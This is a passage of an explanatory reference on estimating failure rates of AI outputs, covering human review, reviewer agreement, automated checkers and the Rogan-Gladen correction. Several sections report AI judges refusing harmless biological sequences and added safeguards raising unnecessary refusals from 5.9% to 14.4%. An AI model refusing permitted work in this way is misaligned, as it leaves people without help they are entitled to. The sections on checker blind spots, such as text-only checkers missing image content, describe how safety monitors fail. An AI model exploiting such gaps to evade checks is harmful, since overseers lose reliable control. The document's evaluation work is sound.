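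Suppose the developer of a platform game generates 10,000 levels and measures each one's steepness and number of enemies. A program places the levels on a grid by these two measures, and darker squares contain more levels. The dark squares show what most players will get. A faint square at the edge might contain a level with 90 enemies that nobody intended. If 150 squares contain levels, a reviewer can play up to two from each, or 300 at most, and will see many unusual levels that a random sample of 300 would probably miss.

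The developer can then set permitted ranges, such as no more than 40 enemies, and have the program reject any level outside them before a player sees it. The developer can also change the game itself. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) mentions a designer who used such a map to adjust his game's mechanics until they matched his goals.

Empty squares are harder to interpret because they can result from a generator's bias towards certain kinds of content or from the choice of measurements. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes scenes for *Super Mario Bros.* sorted by six yes-or-no features, which allow 64 combinations. Some areas of the map were empty because the features depended on one another. An empty square may also represent something possible but rare. By the rule of three, a kind of level that never appears among 10,000 could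 still make up 300 in every million.

The map also has to be redrawn whenever the generator changes. A related method, generative shift analysis, compares the outputs before and after a change to the generator or its settings. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) applies it to programs that build *Minecraft* settlements and also describes several limits of the original mapping method. A map is only as useful as its measurements, and most maps show just two at a time because such maps are easier to read. The mapping method also treats each output separately, although players experience many of them together, and ten levels that are each acceptable may be tedious when played in a row.

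### Why open-ended language is harder to bound

A program can count the enemies in a game level and check whether the count exceeds a limit. But most of what a program can easily measure about a text, such as its length or how positive it sounds, has little to do with whether the text is true or safe. "Give the child 5 ml" and "Give the child 50 ml" would land in the same square on almost any map of such measurements. *The Right Variety* (2023) proposes ways to choose better measurements for expressive range analysis, but a measurement would have to account for the drug and the child's weight to separate these two sentences.

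Researchers have applied the method to systems that generate stories. *Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative* measures the potential for conflict in a story world, without judging the resulting stories. An author could use these measurements to find a story world with too little potential for conflict, but they wouldn't reveal that a character had insulted a real person.

The number of possible texts is also vast. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model chooses from 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. Most are nonsense, but nearly all have some chance of appearing unless the model's developer rules out unlikely tokens. A sample of 10,000 answers therefore reveals little about the most unusual ones.

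Users also influence what a language model writes. A level generator may need only a seed and a few settings, so its developer can run it under the same conditions that players will. A chatbot's answer depends on messages its developer hasn't seen, including some from people trying to make it misbehave. Reviewers can study the answers to their own test questions, but a new question may produce a kind of answer they haven't seen.

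A developer can again put a firm limit on what the model can say by having it choose among approved replies instead of writing its own. This works for a game character with a few hundred lines or a service that answers standard questions about refunds, but not for an assistant that has to summarise a document nobody has reviewed.

### Professionals who check AI drafts

If a company can't restrict the outputs enough, it may ask users to check them. The Post's app advised listeners to "verify information" by comparing the podcast with its source articles. This costs the company almost nothing, but someone who listens to a podcast to avoid reading the news is unlikely to read four articles to check it.

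Professionals who already know the facts can review an output better than other recipients can. Many doctors now use ambient AI scribes, which listen to a patient's visit and draft the medical note. The doctor was in the room and has to approve the note, so nobody has to collect evidence for a separate reviewer or give them access to the patient's record.

This safeguard works only if doctors can recognise the errors and take the time to look for them. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use these tools, says the published evidence on AI-drafted notes addresses neither condition. Most studies measured how much time and effort the tools saved. The paper also cites an argument that reviewing AI text takes more mental effort than people have assumed, because humans tend to take the easiest path and rely too heavily on automation.

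A hospital could estimate how many errors its doctors miss by adding known errors to drafts. Suppose it prepares 200 drafts for simulated visits, puts one error in each of 20 drafts, and asks doctors who took part in those visits to correct them all. If they miss eight of the 20 errors, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. The other 180 drafts would show how often doctors change something that was already right. The miss rate in everyday work could be higher, because doctors may read more carefully during a test, especially when one draft in ten contains an error.

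Studies of ordinary use usually can't provide this figure. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and filled in an error survey for 356 (4.7%) of them. The survey asked about wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations (details the AI had made up) and bias, and physicians rated how much harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. A hospital can use such a survey to learn what goes wrong, but not to count errors that the physicians didn't notice. With so few notes surveyed, the results also may not represent the rest.

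Records of edits have a similar limit. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compares AI drafts with the notes that clinicians approved. This comparison shows what clinicians changed, but a sentence they left unchanged may be correct or may contain an error they missed.

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients suggest that many doctors do read the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they sent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes. Careful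 review may therefore use up much of the time a draft was supposed to save, which gives busy clinics a reason to review less carefully.

Reviewers who miss some errors still prevent harm, but how much harm remains depends on the quality of the drafts. If 20% of drafts contain an error and doctors catch 60% of those, 8% of messages still reach patients with an error. The same systematic review describes a test in which eye specialists graded GPT-4's answers to simulated patient messages. They judged 54% to 90% of the answers appropriate, depending on the subspecialty, and most of the inappropriate ones gave bad recommendations or had incorrect or missing information.

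Even an attentive doctor may lack the facts needed to find an error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes in simulated visits where an interpreter made 20 mistakes.

| Mistakes that reached the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In interpreting the patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In interpreting the doctor | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All mistakes | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

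A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears only the interpreter's version, so a note that repeated an interpreter's mistake would match what the doctor remembered. The patient might notice the mistake, but only if someone translated the note. To catch these mistakes, a hospital would need a bilingual reviewer and a recording of the visit.

### Reviewing flagged outputs and labelling calibration sets

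For outputs that have no professional recipient, a company can use an automated checker to choose which ones its staff read. The checker in the earlier example flagged 2.88% of outputs. At 100 million outputs a day, that would be 2.88 million flags, many of them false alarms, and reviewing them would take 6,000 people even at one minute per flag. A smaller team has to start with the failures that could do the most harm, such as wrong drug doses, and leave minor ones to automatic measures.

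Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can't find what the checker missed. Some reviewers should therefore label a calibration set that includes outputs the checker passed, with enough labels to measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity as precisely as the company needs. This is among the best uses of reviewers' time because the company will use their labels to interpret millions of the checker's results. For the same reason, a mistake in the labels can distort every later estimate.

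Reviewers should label the calibration set without seeing the checker's verdict. If they tend to defer to automation, as doctors may do with automated drafts, seeing the verdict would make them agree with the checker more often, and the checker would look more accurate than it is.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers also disagree with one another, and a high agreement rate can hide this when failures are rare. Suppose two people independently label the same 1,000 outputs.

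| | Reviewer B fails it | Reviewer B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A fails it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewer A passes it | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%, but of the 30 outputs that at least one of them failed, they agree on only ten, or a third. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

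If each reviewer failed 2% of the outputs at random, they would both fail 0.04% and both pass 96.04%, so they would agree on 96.08%. They actually agreed on 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

In the study of interpreters' mistakes, the raters agreed on 39 of 40 decisions (97.5%) about whether a mistake had reached the note. That is slightly lower than in the example above, but kappa would be about 0.95. Just over half of the mistakes had reached the notes, so the raters would have agreed only about half the time by chance.

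Disagreement between reviewers also affects the failure rate. If the company in the example counts only outputs that both reviewers failed, the rate is 1%. If it counts outputs that either of them failed, the rate is 3%. The Post's instruction to fail doubtful scripts moves the rate towards the higher figure, which makes sense for a company looking for problems before a launch. A company comparing two versions of its system can use either method, as long as it uses the same one for both.

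Two sets of labels can give a rough estimate of how many failures both reviewers missed. Reviewer B found ten of the 20 failures reviewer A found, which suggests B finds about half of all failures. B found 20 overall, so there may be about 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 30, so they may both have missed another ten. This calculation assumes that every output they marked as a failure was one, and that they miss failures independently. In practice, both will probably catch the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, so the true number is likely to be higher.

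The company can make these calculations only if it keeps each reviewer's original label. The raters in the interpreter study settled their one disagreement by consensus. That is a sensible way to reach a final answer, but a company that stores only the final answer loses the evidence that anyone disagreed. Before reviewers discuss a case, the company should record each one's label, along with the rule they applied, the evidence they had and their reasons.

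The reasons reviewers disagree help the company decide what to do next. If one reviewer overlooked a sentence, the company can correct the label. If the reviewers interpreted a rule differently, it should rewrite the rule and relabel the affected outputs. Some disagreements will remain because people differ on matters such as when a chatbot's sympathy starts to encourage dependence. The company should keep these outputs in the calibration set, marked as disputed, and report the checker's results on them separately. If it removes them, the set will contain only the easier cases, and the checker will seem more accurate than it is in use.

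## Running an automated checker on every output

The team of 100 reviewers in the earlier example could read one in every 2,100 outputs. An automated checker can label every output, and if it is fast enough, it can stop a bad answer before the user reads it. But it will also flag some sound answers, and on a large service even a tiny share of false alarms affects many users.

### Four kinds of checker

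The simplest checkers apply fixed rules. A program can search for slurs, look for walnuts in a recipe for a user with a nut allergy, or check that every quoted phrase appears in the article an answer cites. These checks need little computing power and always give the same result for the same output, but they match words without regard to meaning. A search for the word "nut" misses marzipan, which contains almonds, and a ban on the word "breast" blocks advice about breast cancer screening. Matching against known material rarely catches newly generated images. For images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends matching tools for known images and trained classifiers for unknown ones.

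A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as failing or sound. It gives each new output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the output if the score is above a chosen threshold. The free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns scores for 13 categories. For seven of these, including hate and harassment, the model checks only text, not images.

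Other checkers compare an answer with its sources. They split the answer into separate claims, find the passage most relevant to each, and fail the answer if a passage contradicts a claim or doesn't support it. Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with 20 supported claims has a 33% chance of failing.

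The company can change a judge's standard by editing the written rule, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two judges that OpenAI released, and reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform them. These judges can also be too slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal judge, Safety Reasoner, will read.

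### Checking before, during or after display

Suppose a chatbot takes eight seconds to write a 400-word answer, and each check takes one second. If the company checks the finished answer before showing any of it, the user waits nine seconds. If the company shows the answer as the chatbot writes it and runs a check every 50 words, the user hardly waits. But the checker then processes the first 50 words, then the first 100, and so on up to 400, which is 1,800 words in total unless it can reuse its earlier work. It also has to judge unfinished text. For example, "Many people take antibiotics for a cold" may look like bad advice until the next sentence explains that they don't work.

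| When the check runs | Delay for the user | Cost | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before display | The time to write and check the whole answer | One fast check per output | All harm from the outputs it flags |
| During display | Slight | Several checks per output | Harm from the part not yet shown |
| After display | None | Lowest, because slow checks can run in batches or on selected outputs | Harm that the user has not yet suffered, if a warning arrives in time |

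Images are well suited to checking before display because users already expect to wait for them and have little use for a partial image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request, any images the user supplies and the finished image. Videos have more parts to check, and OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a safety document for its video generator, lists classifiers that examine frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions.

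Checking afterwards can still protect a user who hasn't acted on the answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose in the evening may not take the drug until morning, which leaves time for a correction. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that it can still intervene without making the user wait. OpenAI also combines slower automated review with human reviewers to look for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some accounts.

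### Why most flags can be wrong

If a service produces 100 million outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is a failure, there are 10,000 failures a day. The table compares two checkers that both have 90% sensitivity.

| | 99% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Failures missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |

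At 99% specificity, the checker flags 111 sound outputs for every failure it catches. Improving its sensitivity would hardly change this, because even a checker that caught all 10,000 failures would have a precision of only 1%. The general formula is

precision = rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − c))

where r is the failure rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. When failures are rare, precision stays low unless the false alarm rate, 1 − c, is about as small as the failure rate. Reaching 90% precision in this example would take a specificity of 99.999%.

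Such high specificity is also hard to confirm. By the rule of three, a company would need to run the checker on about 30,000 sound outputs without a false alarm to show that its specificity is at least 99.99%. Both checkers in the table could look good on a calibration set of 1,000 sound outputs, since even the worse one would raise only about ten false alarms.

A checker with 0.9% precision can still be useful if false alarms do little harm, for example if the company only uses its flags to send outputs to a better checker. But if the company blocked every flagged answer, nearly a million users a day would lose a good one. Automatically rewriting the flagged answers could introduce new errors, as tests by Kumar and colleagues showed.

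### Moving the threshold

The table above compares two checkers. A company that has only the weaker one can raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but the checker will then miss more failures. These invented figures show one checker at three settings.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed failures | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 100 | 4,999,500 | 0.2% |
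| Medium | 90% | 99% | 1,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| High | 60% | 99.99% | 4,000 | 9,999 | 38% |

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the medium threshold causes the least total harm. The low threshold is best for wrong drug doses, where a miss might be as bad as 100,000 false alarms. The high threshold is best for a minor fault such as clumsy wording, where a miss might be as bad as ten false alarms. A company should therefore set a separate threshold for each rule.

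Adding another safeguard, like lowering a threshold, can reduce unsafe outputs but increase unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests in which an extra layer of protection reduced the share of cases with an unsafe image from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share with an unnecessary refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%.

### Using two checkers

Two checkers can raise precision if the company acts only on outputs that both flag. Suppose each has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and their errors are independent. Both will flag 81% of failures (90% of 90%) and 0.01% of sound outputs (1% of 1%). In the example of 100 million outputs, they catch 8,100 failures and raise 9,999 false alarms, for a precision of about 45%.

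The independence assumption matters much more for false alarms than for misses. The pair catches between 80% and 90% of failures however much their misses overlap. But if both checkers wrongly flag the same sound outputs, all 999,900 false alarms remain. *Agentic Security* (2026), which makes the same calculation for software that looks for security flaws, warns that this can happen when both stages use models from one family. So giving the same model a second prompt may add delay without removing many false alarms.

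A company can instead act when either checker flags an output. This catches more failures but produces the false alarms of both. OpenAI's tests of its image generator show how much this choice matters. OpenAI used prompts written to produce unsafe images and measured how many of the resulting unsafe images each check would have caught. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
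|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Caught by both | 68.5% | 37.3% |

If the misses had been independent, the two checks together would have caught 97.1% in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode, where the model reasons and can use tools before it draws. The actual figures are close to these, perhaps because one check covers the request and the other covers the picture. An AI grader decided which images were unsafe, by a consensus of ten judgements, so the test leaves out any unsafe images the grader missed. The results also don't include a false alarm rate.

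Two stages can also save money if an expensive checker runs only on the outputs that a cheap one flags. In the example, a first stage with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of outputs. If the second stage cost 50 times as much per output, using both would cost about 1.5 times as much as using the first alone, while running the second on every output would cost 50 times as much.

A two-stage checker saves little computation if its first stage raises too many false alarms. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that inspects pictures of cloth. Only 8% of the pictures showed a defect, but the first stage forwarded 53% of them, and 85% of those were false alarms, so the system saved only about 5% of the computation. The projected saving was 45% if the first stage wrongly forwarded only 1% of the pictures without a defect.

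The second stage can't catch a failure that the first didn't forward, but it can correct false alarms. In a risk-control system described in *SIRF* (2026), a simple model flags suspicious cases and a larger one reviews them. The larger model escalates about 10% of the flagged cases and releases some that look clearly harmless, while the rest stay under the original restrictions. The released cases were equivalent to about 20% of the simple model's false alarms.

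### How accurate judges are

Automated judges can do well on short, clearly defined safety tasks. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five kinds of judge prompt. One person had labelled all 534 test items, which covered topics such as illegal activity, personal information and factual accuracy. GPT-4o did best when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.96.

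That score comes from test sets with about equal numbers of failures and sound outputs. A judge with 96% precision and 96% sensitivity on such a set would have a false alarm rate of about 4%. In the example of 100 million outputs a day, it would raise about four million false alarms daily, and its precision would fall to 0.24%.

Asking a model to review its own verdict made the results worse for nearly every combination that Biskupski and Kleber tried. Models built for moderation did worse on average than a small general-purpose model at applying the study's own criteria. But one of them, Granite 3 Guardian, beat the general-purpose model in four of the six categories Granite was designed for.

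Judges can be much worse at noticing a mistake in advice that sounds reasonable. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending over 200 hours on the five sets that were new. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (their specificity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their sensitivity).

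Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a checker that passed everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also had the lowest specificity, 83.8%. At these rates, it would correctly flag about 40 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback and wrongly flag about 150.

Voting among all 14 judges gave better estimates of how much of the feedback was valid, but it still missed most of the invalid feedback. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing verdicts, but it caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Flagging anything that at least four judges rejected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback,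 with a specificity of 95.5%. To use either method, the company would have to run 14 models on every output.

A judge can also be reliable on one question about a conversation and unreliable on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 conversations with voice agents, AI systems that handle customer calls. The table shows average scores for the telecom conversations, with human scores from the annotator used as the baseline.

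| | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Goal achieved after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Singh and colleagues link the safety gap partly to cases where the agent handed a risky request to a person. This was the safe choice, but the judges sometimes penalised the agent for not finishing the task. The gap was smaller in retail conversations, where the human average was 0.69 and the judges' averages were 0.51 and 0.43. These averages don't show how often a judge was right about a particular conversation.

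The human annotations used as a reference were also uncertain for some measures. In one telecom setting, the three annotators counted the turns needed to recover from an error, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that agreement with people is weak evidence when those people have not applied a clear standard consistently. They found that studies using one well-known set of human ratings gave their automated judges different definitions of fluency and different rating scales from those the human raters used.

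Judges also make more mistakes when they apply several rules at once. OpenAI gave each judge several policies and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Its two open judges scored 46% and 44%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52%. Scores on this test can be low even when a judge is usually right about each policy. A judge that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. But a company that adds rules should check that the judge still applies the old ones correctly.

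Most of the models in the studies by Jain and colleagues and by Biskupski and Kleber date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer judges may do better. The large differences between tasks are still a good reason to measure a judge on the company's own rules instead of relying on its score elsewhere.

### Error rates in commercial products

Anthropic's published figures show that false alarms can be rare in a live service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the company's classifiers for dangerous content increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared three newer designs.

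| Design | Added computation | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, final version | about 4% | 0.05% |

Some of these refusals were correct, so the final version's specificity was at least about 99.95%. On a service with 100 million queries a day, this version would still refuse 50,000. If 10,000 of the 100 million queries deserved a refusal, at least 40,000 of the refusals would be false alarms.

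The miss rate is harder to measure in ordinary use, so companies usually estimate it with difficult test prompts. According to *Exstill* (2026), the 2025 classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks on Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. That figure does not cover everyday conversations.

Misses also vary by subject. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one of the two new image models still showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts and let 0.52% through as unsafe images. For requests related to wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let 2.86% through, or about one unsafe image for every four blocked prompts. The labels were automated and may contain errors.

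OpenAI's text moderation model also performs better on some categories than others. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1, was 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of this difference may be due to how common each category was in the test data.

Measured precision depends on which flags people review and what they count as confirmation. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would almost double precision. Reviewers at fal, an early tester, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown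 abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal and invideo AI figures aren't comparable, because a company may confirm a violation without banning the user.

### Verdicts that change or are missing

A model judge can give the same output a different verdict on a second run. Biskupski and Kleber ran each combination of 12 models and three prompts five times, at a setting meant to reduce randomness. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination. If verdicts on ordinary outputs changed as often as in the least consistent case, about 4.5 million of 100 million would differ on a second run. The real number may be smaller, because half of the test items were failures and most ordinary outputs are easier to pass.

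A majority vote over three runs makes verdicts steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge flags one faulty answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the runs are independent, voting raises the chance of catching the first answer to 90% but lowers the chance of catching the second to 10%. Repeating the check until an answer passes would be worse than checking once, because the first answer would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

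Automated checkers sometimes return no usable verdict. In the study by Jain and colleagues, this happened with 9.7% of the judges' outputs, mostly because the format was wrong or a field was missing. Better software reduced the share to 3.5%. A company has to decide beforehand whether to block or release an output when the checker returns no usable verdict.

A judge may also refuse to assess dangerous material. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused in Biskupski and Kleber's study. Biskupski and Kleber also had to leave out OpenAI's o-series models because filters on OpenAI's service blocked too many inputs. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models as screeners of biological sequences and recorded how often each refused.

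| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Counting refusals as flags instead of excluding them changed the measured sensitivity by a factor of about ten. Counting them would make the stricter models look much better at finding toxins, even though a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a toxin.

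### False alarms that affect some users more than others

If a service treated those refusals as flags, biologists would be affected most, and an average over all users would barely show it. Suppose a group receives 2% of a service's outputs and has a false alarm rate of 5%, while everyone else has a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 1.08%. But someone in the group who asks for 20 answers a day has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that day, compared with 18% for other users who ask for as many.

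*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), an older audit, found such differences between identity groups. It tested five moderation services on text that should have passed. It divided each group's false alarm rate by the overall rate, so a result above 1 meant that the services wrongly flagged text about that group more often than average. Results were generally above 1 for seven of the nine groups, all except straight people and Christians. The services tended to flag text for reasons that matched stereotypes, labeling text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful.

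That audit describes services as they were in 2024, and more recent evidence is narrower. In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation model, which dates from September 2024, may still be biased against some demographic groups. To reduce this bias, OpenAI had trained the model on pairs of similar sentences, such as an insult aimed at an ethnic group and the same words applied to a blanket. It wanted to teach the model that a word such as "black" or "Latino" isn't hateful by itself.

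Buyers often can't assess an automated checker for bias before choosing it. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* notes that they typically can't learn how a child-safety classifier's performance varies with gender and skin tone. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its new classifier has a section on demographic performance. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the publication of evaluation details as rare in this field.

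### What checkers can and cannot detect

A checker can have a perfect record on sound outputs because it never flags anything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only checkers on content that reached the system as images. They blocked none of the 100 harmful items, 100 harmless items chosen to be difficult, or 100 ordinary items, so their specificity was 100% and their sensitivity was zero. The same checkers could tell harmful items from harmless ones on ordinary text. A company should therefore test its checker on known failures in every format its system produces.

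| Result | Type of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caught well | Sexual images | OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of test prompts and let through 0.52% as unsafe images |
| Caught well | Short, clearly harmful text | The best judge tested by Biskupski and Kleber had an F1 score of 0.96 across all tasks |
| Caught poorly | Plausible but wrong advice on programming | Most judges tested by Jain and colleagues caught less than 25% |
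| Caught poorly | Images related to wrongdoing | OpenAI's safeguards blocked 10.2% of test prompts and let through 2.86% as unsafe images |
| Caught poorly | Unsafe actions that depend on context | In telecom calls, Singh and colleagues found average safety scores of 0.99 from a person and about 0.2 from judges |
| Cannot see | Content in a format the checker does not receive | Text-only checkers in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked none of 300 items |
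| Cannot see | Conflict with a source the checker does not have | Judges tested by Kumar and colleagues without the document did little better than guessing |
| Cannot see | Unequal treatment of users | A single output contains no comparison, as with the $60,000 and $66,000 salary advice |

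## Estimating the true failure rate from an imperfect checker

A company that runs an automated checker on every output still has reason to sample, because the share of outputs the checker flags includes false alarms and leaves out the failures it misses. A checker with 99% specificity would flag 1% of outputs even if the system never failed.

For this checker, false alarms and misses cancel out only when about 9% of outputs are failures. The share of outputs it flags overstates the failure rate when failures are rarer than that and understates it when they are more common.

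### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A company that knows its checker's error rates can work backwards from the flagged share. Let r be the true failure rate, f the flagged share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The checker flags a share s of the failures and a share 1 − c of the sound outputs, so

f = rs + (1 − r)(1 − c)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives f = r(s + c − 1) + 1 − c, and therefore

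r = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In this reference's first table of checker results, the flagged share was 2.88%, the sensitivity was 90% and the specificity was 98%. The formula gives 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%, which was the true rate.

Now suppose that a checker flags 1.5% of outputs and that its sensitivity is 90%. The estimate depends heavily on its specificity.

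| Specificity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.56% |
| 99.5% | 1.12% |

An error of half a percentage point in the specificity can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.56% to 0.63%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

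An estimate of zero means only that false alarms could account for all the flags. If the specificity were below 98.5%, the formula would give a negative rate.

When failures are rare, correcting for the checker's errors can require the human labelling that the checker was meant to avoid. To measure a specificity near 99% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 990,000 randomly chosen sound outputs (0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001²), which would take one person about eight years at a minute each. Labelling 990,000 random outputs and ignoring the checker would give a more precise failure rate than the correction could.

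### The calibration set and the confidence interval

Few companies could label that many outputs, so they have to show how much uncertainty a smaller calibration set leaves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a procedure for this. They count correct answers as positives, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse. With failures as the positives, the steps are:

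1. Run the checker on a large random sample of n outputs and record the flagged share.
2. Have people label a calibration set, and run the checker on it to estimate its sensitivity and specificity.
3. Apply the Rogan-Gladen correction.
4. Calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both sets of outputs.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + r²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

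where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound outputs and failures in the calibration set. The first term comes from the large sample, the next from the estimated specificity and the last from the estimated sensitivity. The denominator magnifies all three when the checker is poor. A judge with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity, close to many of those that Jain and colleagues tested, would multiply the standard error by nearly five.

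Suppose the checker flags 1.5% of a million outputs. In a calibration set of 9,900 sound outputs and 100 failures, it flags 99 of the sound outputs and 90 of the failures. The estimated failure rate is again 0.56%. With Lee and colleagues' small adjustments for limited samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33% to 0.79%. About 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so running the checker on another 100 million outputs would hardly narrow the interval. An interval that ignored the checker's errors would run from 1.48% to 1.52%, which is both too narrow and too high.

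Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. For six models, the intervals contained the true share of votes won in 95% to 99% of trials, but their average width ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points.

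#### Dividing the labels

Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of labels between failures and sound outputs. If the checker is fairly accurate, the best ratio is approximately

failures / sound outputs = (flagged share / passed share) × √(miss rate / false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives about one failure for every 21 sound outputs. The formula uses the flagged share to stand in for the unknown failure rate, which works poorly when most flags are false. With the corrected rate of 0.56%, the best ratio is closer to one in 59. Choosing between these two ratios has little effect on the width of the interval, but an equal split of failures and sound outputs would make it about 39% wider. A random sample of 10,000 outputs, with about 56 failures, would give an interval almost as narrow as the best split.

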